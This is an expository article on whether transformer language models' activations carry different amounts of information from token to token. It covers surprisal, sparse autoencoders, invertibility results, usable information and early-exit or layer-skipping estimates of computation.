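# Does the information a language model represents vary from token to token?

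## Tokens, activations and the equal treatment of every token

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each piece of text that could come next. These pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words, or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. To write a reply, a model picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

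Nearly all current language models are transformers. To turn text into probabilities, a transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, and each layer adds to it. These vectors, called activations, all have the same length and must hold everything the network has computed about the text so far. Some tokens are far easier to predict than others, which suggests that some activations may hold more information. Whether they do, and what "more" would mean, matters to anyone who reads activations to check on a model.

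### One sentence through a transformer

The unfinished sentence "Last but not least, 17 plus 26 is" has nine tokens if the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, makes one token of each word, each number and the comma. (Real tokenizers vary, and some cut numbers into digits.) Predicting "least" after "Last but not" is easy because hardly anything else can follow. It is harder to predict 43 after "is", because the model has to do the addition or have memorised the sum.

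The model first looks up each of the nine tokens in a table that holds one vector, called an embedding, for every entry in the vocabulary. In Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined, each vector has 4,096 numbers. At this stage, the vector for "not" is the same wherever the token appears.

The vectors then pass through the model's layers, of which Gaperon has 32. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, is the only place where information passes from one token to another. For the token "is", the layer computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from each token up to and including "is". The comparisons give weights that sum to one. The layer uses them to take a weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values, and adds the result to the vector at "is". Several attention heads do this in parallel,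 each with its own queries, keys and values, so one head could bring in information about 17 while another brings in information about 26. The second part, the feed-forward network, processes each token's vector separately.

Attention at each token covers only that token and earlier ones, so the vector at "not" contains no information about the sum, and it would be the same however the sentence continued.

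Neither part of a layer overwrites what was there. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at one token as

$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and the two other terms are what attention and the feed-forward network add. The usual name for this running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, liken its dimensions to memory or bandwidth: once a layer has added something, it stays until another layer cancels it. They expected the space to be crowded. A feed-forward network typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model the stream has to carry the output of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. They also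 saw hints, though no more than hints, that some neurons and heads mostly clear out what earlier layers wrote.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score for each entry in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their total:

$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$

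This happens at every position. The activation vector at each token is used to predict the next token, so the vector at "not" produces a prediction that should match "least", and the vector at "is" produces the prediction for 43.

### The same layers for a cliché and a sum

By the end of this process, Gaperon has computed 33 vectors at "not", one for the embedding and one after each layer, for a total of 135,168 numbers. It has computed exactly as many at "is". Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, suggest that much of this uniform computation is unnecessary. Mohammed (2026), in *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers*, argues that a common token in a predictable setting needs far less processing than a rare one in a new construction. The architecture does pass both tokens through every layer, but the difference in how much processing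 they need is a hypothesis, and Mohammed's own experiments used networks of only five or six million parameters.

Today's large models are more complicated than Gaperon, but most of the added features still treat every token equally. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, each with 384 experts for the router to choose from and one more that every token uses. The router can choose different experts for "not" and "is", but it always chooses six, so every token uses 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. The model also widens the residual stream fourfold for every token, from 7,168 numbers to 28,672. Some designs do use more computation on some tokens than on others. Looped models, for example, pass activations through the same block of layers several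 times, and the number of passes can vary. *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage* (2026) defines the depth of a standard model as the number of distinct layers that a token goes through in sequence.

Attention is the real exception. At "not", each head compares one query with three keys, counting the token's own. At "is", it compares one query with nine. The whole nine-token prompt takes 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 comparisons per head and layer, and a prompt of twice the length takes 171, almost four times as many. *Latent Sparse Attention* (Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general rule that the computation for one new token grows in proportion to the length T of the text before it, and the computation for reading a whole text grows with T². So a token late in a long document gets more computation than an early one, but it does so because of its position. The nine-thousandth token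 takes more computation than the ninth whether it finishes a cliché or a calculation, and its vector has the same number of dimensions.

Engineers have been working to reduce even this growth. In sparse attention, a component called an indexer uses a quick calculation to score the earlier tokens, and full attention then processes only a fixed number of them. The indexer usually still has to score every earlier token, so its own computation grows with the length of the text. At 10 million tokens, Kubicek and colleagues found that it took 98% of the time that one attention layer of the model GLM-5.3-Flash spent reading its prompt. Their own method sorts earlier tokens into a tree of clusters, so that the search per token can grow with the logarithm of the length, and *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) achieves the same growth rate with its own hierarchy. DeepSeek combines several such savings,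 and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that lengthening the text 256-fold, from about 4,000 tokens to a million, raises the computation for each generated token by only a quarter.

That model breaks the rule of equal depth. Its 40 layers form two halves, and most prompt tokens skip nearly all the computation in the upper half. Each of these tokens uses 8 billion parameters, compared with 16 billion for each token the model generates. The difference again doesn't depend on difficulty, so a hard sum in the prompt gets less computation than a cliché in the reply.

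### Surprisal and entropy

Surprisal is one measure of how predictable a token was, calculated from the model's output probabilities. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and it is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Suppose that after "Last but not" a model gives "least" a probability of 0.97 and three other tokens 0.01 each. The surprisal is 0.04 bits if "least" comes next and 6.6 bits if one of the others does.

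Output entropy is the average surprisal that the model should expect by its own probabilities, before anyone knows the next token:

$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$

For the cliché, the entropy is 0.97 × 0.044 + 3 × 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.24 bits. After "17 plus 26 is", a weak model might give 43 a probability of 1/2, 42 a probability of 1/4, and 33 (the answer if one forgets to carry) and 44 a probability of 1/8 each. The surprisals are then 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and the entropy is 1.75 bits. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the highest possible entropy is about 17 bits, when every token is equally likely.

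Surprisals add up along a text because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). The standard training objective is to lower the average surprisal over a very large body of text. Papers often report this average in nats, which use natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

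A stronger model that adds correctly might give 43 a probability of 0.99, which is a surprisal of 0.014 bits, lower than that of "least". A token can therefore have low surprisal either because predicting it took little computation or because the model did the computation correctly.

### Fixed and variable codes

Entropy has a second meaning, which is more directly about how much space something takes up. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which founded information theory, illustrates it with a source that sends four messages with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the same as the weak model's guesses. We can record these messages in binary using codes of equal length, or using short codes for the common messages and long codes for the rare ones.

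| Message | Probability | Surprisal | Fixed-length code | Variable-length code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 bit | 00 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 bits | 01 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 bits | 10 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 bits | 11 | 111 |

The fixed code uses 2 bits for every message. The variable code uses ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits on average. No code that allows exact recovery can average less, because 1.75 bits is the entropy of the source. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the reader doesn't need gaps between them. For example, 011010 can only be A, C, B. A typical run of eight messages takes 14 bits instead of 16, although C and D now take 3 bits each instead of 2. If all four messages were equally likely, the entropy would be 2 bits and the fixed code would be the best one.

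The length of a message in the fixed code doesn't show how much information it carries. Every message takes two places, though A carries one bit and D carries three. Activations also have a fixed size. If each of Gaperon's 4,096 numbers takes 16 bits of storage, the vector takes 65,536 bits at both "not" and "is". We can't tell how much of that space is used from the output entropy either. Seventeen bits would be enough to identify any next token, but attention at later tokens also uses information from the vector. Elhage and colleagues think that part of the residual stream is often dedicated to information about tokens other than the current one.

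### Taking an activation apart

Shannon's calculation needs a list of the possible messages and their probabilities. For activations there is no such list, and researchers have to learn one from data. Their most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the basic version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, describe, an encoder takes the activation x and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

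$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so most features are off. A decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{pre}}$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in the residual stream, and the columns together are the dictionary. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, which keeps the number of active features small. At "is", one might hope to find separate features for addition, two-digit numbers and a number coming next. The active-feature count, often written L0, is the number of features with a strength above zero. Some recipes let it vary from token to token, while others fix it in advance.

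The reconstruction is never perfect. Gao and colleagues divide its error by the error of always guessing the mean activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the mean. One minus this ratio is the fraction of variance explained. Their largest dictionary, for OpenAI's GPT-4, had 16 million features. When they replaced the real activations with its reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computation. The reconstructions evidently left out information that GPT-4 uses. A count of active features therefore covers only the features in one dictionary, and an activation with a low count may be simple or may be badly described by that dictionary.

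Still, the feature count can differ between "not" and "is", even though their vectors must have the same length. The fixed length leaves open whether the vector's content varies from token to token.

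## What it could mean for one token to carry more information than another

One activation can carry more information than another of the same length in several senses. It could narrow down the preceding text further, or a particular decoder, such as a linear classifier, could extract more from it. The model could be less certain of the next token, or could have needed more of its layers to predict it. A sparse autoencoder could find more active features in the activation, or storing it could take more bits. These six quantities can rank the same tokens differently, and most of them are undefined until someone makes a choice, such as which classifier or autoencoder to use.

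| Quantity | What it measures | What we must choose first | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the preceding text | How far the activation narrows down which text came before | A probability distribution over texts | A set |
| Extractable information | How much better a reader predicts something with the activation than without it | The reader, the thing to predict and a set of examples | A set, with a version for single cases |
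| Output uncertainty | The entropy of the next-token probabilities | Nothing beyond the model | One activation |
| Computation used | How much of the network the prediction needed | How large a change in the prediction to tolerate | The processing of one token |
| Active-feature count | How many dictionary features rebuild the activation | A dictionary | One activation |
| Description length | How many bits it takes to write the activation down | A code and an accuracy | One activation, under a code learned from a set |

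The usual measure of information about the text is mutual information, $I(S;R) = H(S) - H(S \mid R)$. This is the entropy of the text $S$ minus the entropy that remains once we know the activation $R$, and it is an average over many texts. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Planning from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, compressed groups of activations into discrete codes and measured the mutual information between the codes. They acknowledge that this describes a model on average and can't be used to interpret a single prompt. Similarly, *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the entropy of Llama 3.2-1B's activations rises with the number of preceding tokens and then levels off. That result compares all sixteenth tokens with all thirty-second tokens, so it doesn't show whether the sixteenth token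 of one sentence holds more information than the sixteenth token of another. Intrinsic dimension isn't defined for a single activation, because one point doesn't vary in any direction.

Output entropy is a property of a single activation, but a coarse one. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a choice between two tokens can have the same entropy as a distribution spread over many. The variance of the surprisal, called varentropy, distinguishes the two cases.

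### Different texts leave different activations

The strictest reading of "information" allows the reader unlimited computation and precision. One might expect even this reader to find some texts indistinguishable, because parts of a transformer discard information when taken alone. Normalization removes a vector's overall length, for example, and attention averages many vectors into one. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that whole models almost never do this. If training starts from random parameters and takes any finite number T of gradient steps, then with probability one

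$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$

where $s$ and $s'$ are prompts up to the maximum length and $r$ is the final activation at the last token.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's parameters. If the network's components are smooth enough, this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and a random draw of parameters has probability zero of landing in such a set. The proof therefore only needs to find one setting of the parameters that gives the two prompts different activations. If the prompts differ in the last token, a network whose layers add nothing has this property. If they differ earlier, one attention head can attend to the first mismatch and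 copy it to the last position. Training doesn't undo this, because gradient steps don't map a region of parameters with positive volume onto a set with zero volume. Two prompts can still have the same activation if someone chooses the parameters deliberately, for example by giving two vocabulary entries the same embedding.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none at any layer. Then they took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. Again they found none. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt from the activations at all its positions in one layer. It works from left to right, trying candidates for each token until the model reproduces the observed activation. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each,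 it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations, taking 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour.

They did not have an efficient way to recover the prompt from the last activation alone. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that, in general, recovery has a single correct answer, but that answer is hard to compute.

If an activation determines the text so far, its information about that text equals the information in the text. For a single prompt, this is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. A token can't reduce the total, but it may add very little, as "least" does after "Last but not" (0.04 bits). By this measure, the last token of a text always holds at least as much information as any earlier one, whether it is a name or a comma, and the total doesn't measure what the model has computed.

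*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from activations to next-token probabilities with a small change. In principle, then, the exact probabilities after "17 plus 26 is" also determine the whole prompt, including "Last but not least".

Computers have limited precision, and a vector like Gaperon's has only 65,536 bits. Specifying a prompt of 4,000 arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 67,900 bits, so some prompts of that length must share an activation. They may all be gibberish, since ordinary text is much more predictable. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) tested coarser rounding on a sample built from 100,000 texts. Rounding the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8 bits per number caused no collisions, but rounding them to 4 bits made 1,713 pairs of prompts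 identical. Rounding can't cause a collision if its step is smaller than the distance between the two closest activations divided by the square root of the number of entries in the vector. Among the pairs that were hardest to tell apart, changing one token also moved the activation less as the context grew longer. Details of a long text can therefore remain in the activation as differences too small for most readers to use.

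### How much text fits in one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a language model with frozen parameters can recover from one vector, which the invertibility result does not establish. They put a single trainable vector in front of a text and adjusted it by gradient descent until the model predicted at least 99% of the text's tokens correctly. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens.

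Fan fiction that appeared online after October 2024 gave the same maximum, so memorised books can't explain the result. For random sequences of words, the maximum was 792 tokens. The vector reduced the model's total surprisal by similar amounts in both cases, 4,866 bits for passages from books and 4,541 bits for random words. The limit therefore depends on how unpredictable the text is and hardly at all on its length. The model can predict much of a novel without the vector, which has to supply only the rest.

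Even so, the model used only about 28% of the vector's capacity for books. The vector's 65,536 bits could encode about 3,860 tokens, but the gain was 1,094, counting only tokens that the model couldn't predict without the vector. The amount also depends on which model reads the vector. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B have input vectors of the same size, but the maximum was 160 tokens for Pythia and 512 for Llama.

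Each of these vectors comes from a separate optimisation run on one text and enters the model at its input. A model reading normally need not produce anything like them. But the experiment shows that one vector can hold a long passage in a form that a model can use, so lack of space is probably not why ordinary activations are simple.

### What a particular reader can extract

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues identified this problem in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), before anyone had proved that activations are unique. They assumed uniqueness for BERT, an earlier kind of transformer that reads in both directions. It follows that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about, say, a word's part of speech as the sentence itself does. Processing the sentence can't add information, according to a theorem called the data-processing inequality. They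 concluded that researchers needed a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied one. They illustrate it with an encrypted message, which contains the sender's plans in Shannon's sense but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. Their definition fixes a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may use, for example all linear classifiers. The usable information that X gives about Y is

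$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average surprisal about Y that any predictor in the family can reach when it sees X, and $\varnothing$ stands for seeing nothing. If the family contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, decryption increases usable information, even though it adds nothing in Shannon's sense. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the matching case for neural networks: if a representation encodes Y in a highly nonlinear form, total information can be high and usable information low.

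*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) introduced a version for single cases. Suppose we want to read the sum from the activation at "is" in "17 plus 26 is". If both numbers are random two-digit numbers, 24 of the 8,100 possible pairs add up to 43, so a reader without the activation should give 43 a surprisal of 8.4 bits. If the activation raises the reader's probability for 43 to one half, the surprisal falls to 1 bit, and the activation's value is 7.4 bits. If the activation instead lowers the probability to one in a thousand, its value is −1.6 bits. Each value is for a single activation, but it also depends on the question, the reader and the examples the reader learned from.

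Another measure is how well the preceding text can be reconstructed from a token's activations. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a language model to do this, using activations merged across all layers. On fragments of Wikipedia, determiners and punctuation allowed the best reconstructions and nouns the worst, in every model they examined from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Their score is the surprisal of the true text given the activation. Unlike usable information, it doesn't subtract what the reader could have guessed without the activation, so text that is easy to guess scores well whatever the activation holds. Still, the differences are striking if a reader with unlimited computation could recover the text from any of these tokens, because they would then reflect how easily a trained reader can do it.

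### Counting the bits in a sparse code

Description length is the number of bits we need to write an activation down so that someone else can rebuild it to a chosen accuracy. We have to choose an accuracy because an exact real number takes infinitely many bits. If we simply round each of an activation's 4,096 numbers, halving the rounding error adds another 4,096 bits.

A sparse autoencoder offers a shorter code. With a dictionary of 32,768 features, naming the 16 that are active means picking one of $\binom{32768}{16}$ possible sets, which takes about 196 bits. Naming 64 takes about 664. That is less than four times as many, because the order of the features doesn't matter and ignoring it saves more in a longer list. Recording each strength with 7 bits brings the totals to 308 and 1,112 bits. (If the number of active features varies, the receiver also has to learn the number, which takes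 a few bits more.)

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, build a theory of sparse autoencoders on this idea. Imagine sending a large set of activations to a friend. We send the decoder once, and then a list of active features and strengths for each activation. The minimum-description-length principle is to prefer the autoencoder that makes the whole message shortest at a given accuracy. For a large set, the cost of the decoder becomes negligible, and the cost per activation is at most about

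$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$

where $L_0$ is the active-feature count, B the bits per strength and D the size of the dictionary. For an autoencoder on GPT-2 with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 numbers directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376. The comparison flatters the autoencoder, as Ayonrinde and colleagues admit, because its reconstructions explain only 93% of the variance.

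The sparsest possible code is not the shortest. At the extreme, the dictionary has one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, and each activation uses one feature. Naming that feature takes 128 × 15.6, or about 1,999 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, which is this number multiplied by 7. Their formula would add 7 instead and give 2,006. Both figures are well above 1,405.) This code names the prompt, so anyone who has GPT-2 can run it and recompute the activation exactly, which brings back the strictest reading of information. For a short prompt, naming the tokens can be the shortest option. Nine tokens at 17 bits each take 153 bits, fewer than the names of 16 features. The length of a description therefore depends on how much computation we expect the receiver to do.

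A small example based on their toy model shows that a dictionary with fewer active features on average can need a longer description. Suppose an activation can contain two independent properties, A and B, each present half the time. A dictionary with one feature for each property has an average of one active feature and needs 2 bits. A dictionary with separate features for "only A", "only B" and "both" has an average of 0.75 active features but needs 2.43 bits when the three features are coded separately. If A and B always occurred together, the second dictionary would have the shorter description, because it would use only the "both" feature, which needs 1 bit.

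Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length to choose between dictionaries. To compare tokens under one dictionary, we can use Shannon's variable-length code, which gives common features shorter names. A feature that is active at half of all tokens then takes 1 bit to name, and one that is active at one token in 32,768 takes 15. Two activations with 16 features each can have very different description lengths if one of them uses rarer features. With fixed-length names, an autoencoder that always uses 16 features gives every token the same description length, and the differences between tokens appear in its reconstruction error instead.

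### Four tokens, several rankings

The definitions also give different results for real tokens. For example, a 200-token paragraph might mention a rare surname twice, and the tokenizer might split the surname into several tokens. We can compare the activations at four tokens: the first token of the surname's second mention, halfway through the paragraph; the full stop at the end; the special marker that many models place before every text; and the equals sign in a separate prompt, "17 + 26 =". If the paragraph's surprisal averages 4 bits per token, the strictest reading assigns about 400 bits to the surname token and 800 to the full stop. It assigns the equals sign 13 bits from the two numbers and a few more from the format.

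The opening marker carries exactly zero information about the text, because nothing precedes it and its activation is the same every time. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that early layers add enormous values to a few of its dimensions, often several orders of magnitude above the usual scale, and that late layers cancel them. In between, the activation is nearly constant and works like an extra parameter of the model. Many attention heads put most of their weight on such a token, which is then called an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that models use the sink to avoid mixing the other tokens' information too much. The marker therefore matters a great deal to the model despite carrying no information about the text. A code that rounds every number would use thousands of bits to store the marker's activation,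 although a code with a reserved entry for it would use almost none.

It is harder to say how much information a full stop carries. Razzhigaev and colleagues' results suggest that its activation is among the easiest to rebuild the paragraph from. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) supports this for GPT-2. In layers 7 to 11, the model still answered questions well when the experimenters set nearly all activations to zero except those at full stops and question marks. The experimenters found no such consistent pattern in DeepSeek or Gemma models. A full stop can also become an attention sink. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports huge activation values at "Summer" and at the first full stop in the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." So a full stop's activation might hold an accessible summary in one model and be nearly constant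 in another.

At the start of the surname's second mention, the model can copy the rest of the name from the first. It does this with induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) shows that small circuits of these heads can be enough. The output entropy is therefore low, and the computation is probably modest. But a name also has its own meaning. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) hypothesizes that frequent or vague words absorb more from their context because they carry less by themselves, which would fit the poor reconstructions from nouns. A reader who wants to know whom the paragraph is about might still learn more from the name than from the full stop.

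A model that can add has low output entropy at the equals sign, and we would expect the sum to be easy to read from its activation there. Little text precedes the equals sign. The table gives the likely position of each token for such a model, and its entries for entropy and computation are reasoned guesses.

| Token | Information about earlier text | Earlier text a trained reader can rebuild | Output entropy | Computation needed |
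|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second mention of a rare name | About 400 bits | Little, if it behaves like other nouns | Low | Modest: copying |
| Full stop after the paragraph | About 800 bits | Much, in some models | High | Unclear |
| Opening marker | 0 bits | None | Highest | None: one stored vector would do |
| Equals sign after a sum | A little over 13 bits | Almost all of a very short text | Low | Probably the most |

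The full stop ranks first by information about the text, the marker by entropy, and the equals sign by computation. The number of active features could give another order, but we would have to measure it to find out. An autoencoder that fixes the number of active features per token would give all four tokens the same count.

### From more computation to more information

Even if a model needed more computation at one token than at another, its activation there may not represent more information. That conclusion depends on four premises, each of which can be false.

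1. *The model really needed more computation at this token.* Researchers have to estimate the need, usually by removing parts of the network and checking whether the prediction changes. The estimate depends on which parts they remove and how much change they allow. (Computation density is one such estimate.)
2. *The extra computation left a lasting mark on the activation.* Sun and colleagues' early and late layers do a lot of work at the opening marker, but the late layers mostly undo what the early ones added. A layer can also refine a prediction that the activation already contained.
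3. *The mark added information.* Computation often throws information away. Two random two-digit numbers contain 13 bits between them, but their sum contains only 7.2, because many pairs have the same sum. An activation that kept only the answer would hold less than one that kept the question.
4. *The chosen measure of information goes up when information does.* A dictionary might describe the two numbers with several features and the finished sum with one, or it might have no feature for the sum at all.

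A transformer can add the sum to the residual stream and still keep the numbers. More features may then be active, but the information about the text stays the same because the numbers already determined the sum.

The inference is more plausible for extractable information. As Xu and colleagues showed, computation can increase what a limited reader extracts, and *Data Checklist* (2024) adds that it makes existing information more usable without creating any. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) addresses the same paradox by distinguishing between structure that an observer with limited computation can learn and content that looks random to that observer. If a model uses ten layers to compute a sum, a linear classifier will probably find the sum more easily after those layers than before them. This supports a claim about one answer and one kind of reader. The same layers could make the original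 numbers harder to read, so the total extractable information across all possible questions might increase or decrease.

Little computation doesn't imply little information either. A single attention head can bring information from hundreds of earlier tokens into the representation of a full stop, even if the next token is easy to predict and the model could have skipped most of its layers. A correlation between computation and the number of active features wouldn't be enough to show a direct link, because both could depend on position in the text or on the kind of token. A fair test would be to compare tokens of the same kind, at similar positions and with similar surprisal, and check whether those that need more layers still have more active features at equal reconstruction error.

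## How much of an ordinary network each prediction needs

An ordinary transformer runs all its layers at every token, so its running time doesn't show how much of the network each prediction needed. To estimate that, researchers leave out part of the network and check whether the prediction stays the same. Stopping after an early layer gives an exit depth, and cutting individual connections gives a computation density. Both estimates are relevant to the first premise in the argument from computation to information, that the model needed more computation at one token than at another.

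### Reading a prediction from an early layer

Since all layers add to the same residual stream, we can put the vector after layer 20 through the same final step as the vector after the last layer. The usual name for this technique is the logit lens. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, write the early prediction at layer $\ell$ as

$\tilde{p}_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_\ell))$

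which is the formula for the model's output with $h_\ell$ in place of $h_L$. It gives the prediction that the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

To save computation, a model has to stop before its final prediction is available. The common solution is to stop once the probability of the top token passes a threshold. In a hypothetical example with a threshold of 0.9, the early predictions after "Last but not" give "least" a probability of 0.2 at layer 10, 0.7 at layer 15 and 0.93 at layer 20, so the model stops at layer 20. After "17 plus 26 is", no token passes 0.9 until layer 30. Lowering the threshold saves more computation but produces more wrong tokens.

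Schuster and colleagues developed this idea in 2022 as confident adaptive language modelling, or CALM. They started with a model whose intermediate layers had already been trained to predict, and looked for the best rule for stopping, according to *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024). *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (Bae, 2025) lists several practical problems with using a threshold to decide when to stop, including that the best threshold differs between tasks and that checking for an exit adds overhead.

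Elhoushi and colleagues also tested a model without any such training, Llama 7B, by giving it the start of a Python function to complete and applying the logit lens at every layer. On average, a token needed 23.45 of the 32 layers, so even a perfect stopping rule that added no computation could save only about a quarter of the total. The number of layers a token needed did not match how difficult a programmer would consider it. For example, the word "for" at the start of a loop needed all 32 layers. At another token, the prediction became "range" as early as layer 7, changed to something else between layers 22 and 26, and then changed back. The exit depth of that token is 7 if we want the first layer that agrees with the final prediction, or 26 if we want the first layer after which the prediction stays the same.

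To make early exits more useful, Elhoushi and colleagues skipped layers at random during training, later layers more often than earlier ones, and trained the unembedding matrix to predict from every layer. A model trained this way can draft several tokens using its early layers and then check them all at once with the remaining layers, which made generation 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast. So a token's exit depth depends partly on training, and the same sentence can have earlier exits in a model trained this way.

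The exit layer also depends on how we read the activation. The logit lens can only detect an answer that is already in a form the unembedding matrix can decode. Curth and colleagues mention an alternative, the tuned lens, which trains a small linear translator for each layer and can find predictions that the logit lens misses. A late exit may therefore mean that the model hadn't computed the answer earlier, or only that the lens we used couldn't extract it, which is the same problem we met with usable information.

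### Newer models leave less to skip

Early exit would work best if the system had the final output in advance and could stop as soon as an early layer came close to it. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) simulates this best case. The simulation compares each layer's scores for all vocabulary entries with the scores after the last layer, and stops when the cosine similarity passes a threshold. For each model and test, the paper uses the threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most five percentage points. The tests were MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and GSM8K (school maths problems).

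| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

These savings are tiny, much smaller than the quarter that the Python example suggested. The Python example covered one prompt and required only that the most likely token be the same, whereas Wei and colleagues required the whole list of scores to be similar and used one threshold at every layer. The most likely token may stop changing long before the probabilities of the other tokens do.

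They also found that the cosine similarity between intermediate and final activations rises with depth in much the same way regardless of the input, and concluded that the pattern depends largely on the model and only weakly on individual tokens. This counts against large differences between tokens, but cosine similarity is a coarse measure, since a small change in direction can change the prediction from 42 to 43.

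The newer GPT-OSS-20B allowed more skipping than Llama2-7B, and larger models generally scored better on a combined measure of skipping and similarity. Further training had the opposite effect in two models. In Pythia-12B, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training, the middle layers became less like the final layer as training went on. In Qwen3-4B, instruction tuning delayed the match with the final layer.

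### Leaving out layers in the middle

A model can skip a layer and continue with the next instead of stopping altogether. Skipping makes later tokens harder to process, because their attention at each layer needs that layer's keys and values from every earlier token. *SafeDepth* (2026) describes a common solution.

 

At a skipped layer, the model still stores the token's keys and values, and a small trained network called an adapter supplies a substitute for the layer's output. Another small network, called a router, selects which layers to skip at each token. The original model stays frozen. *SafeDepth* (2026) also reports that running more layers didn't consistently make such a model's answers safer.

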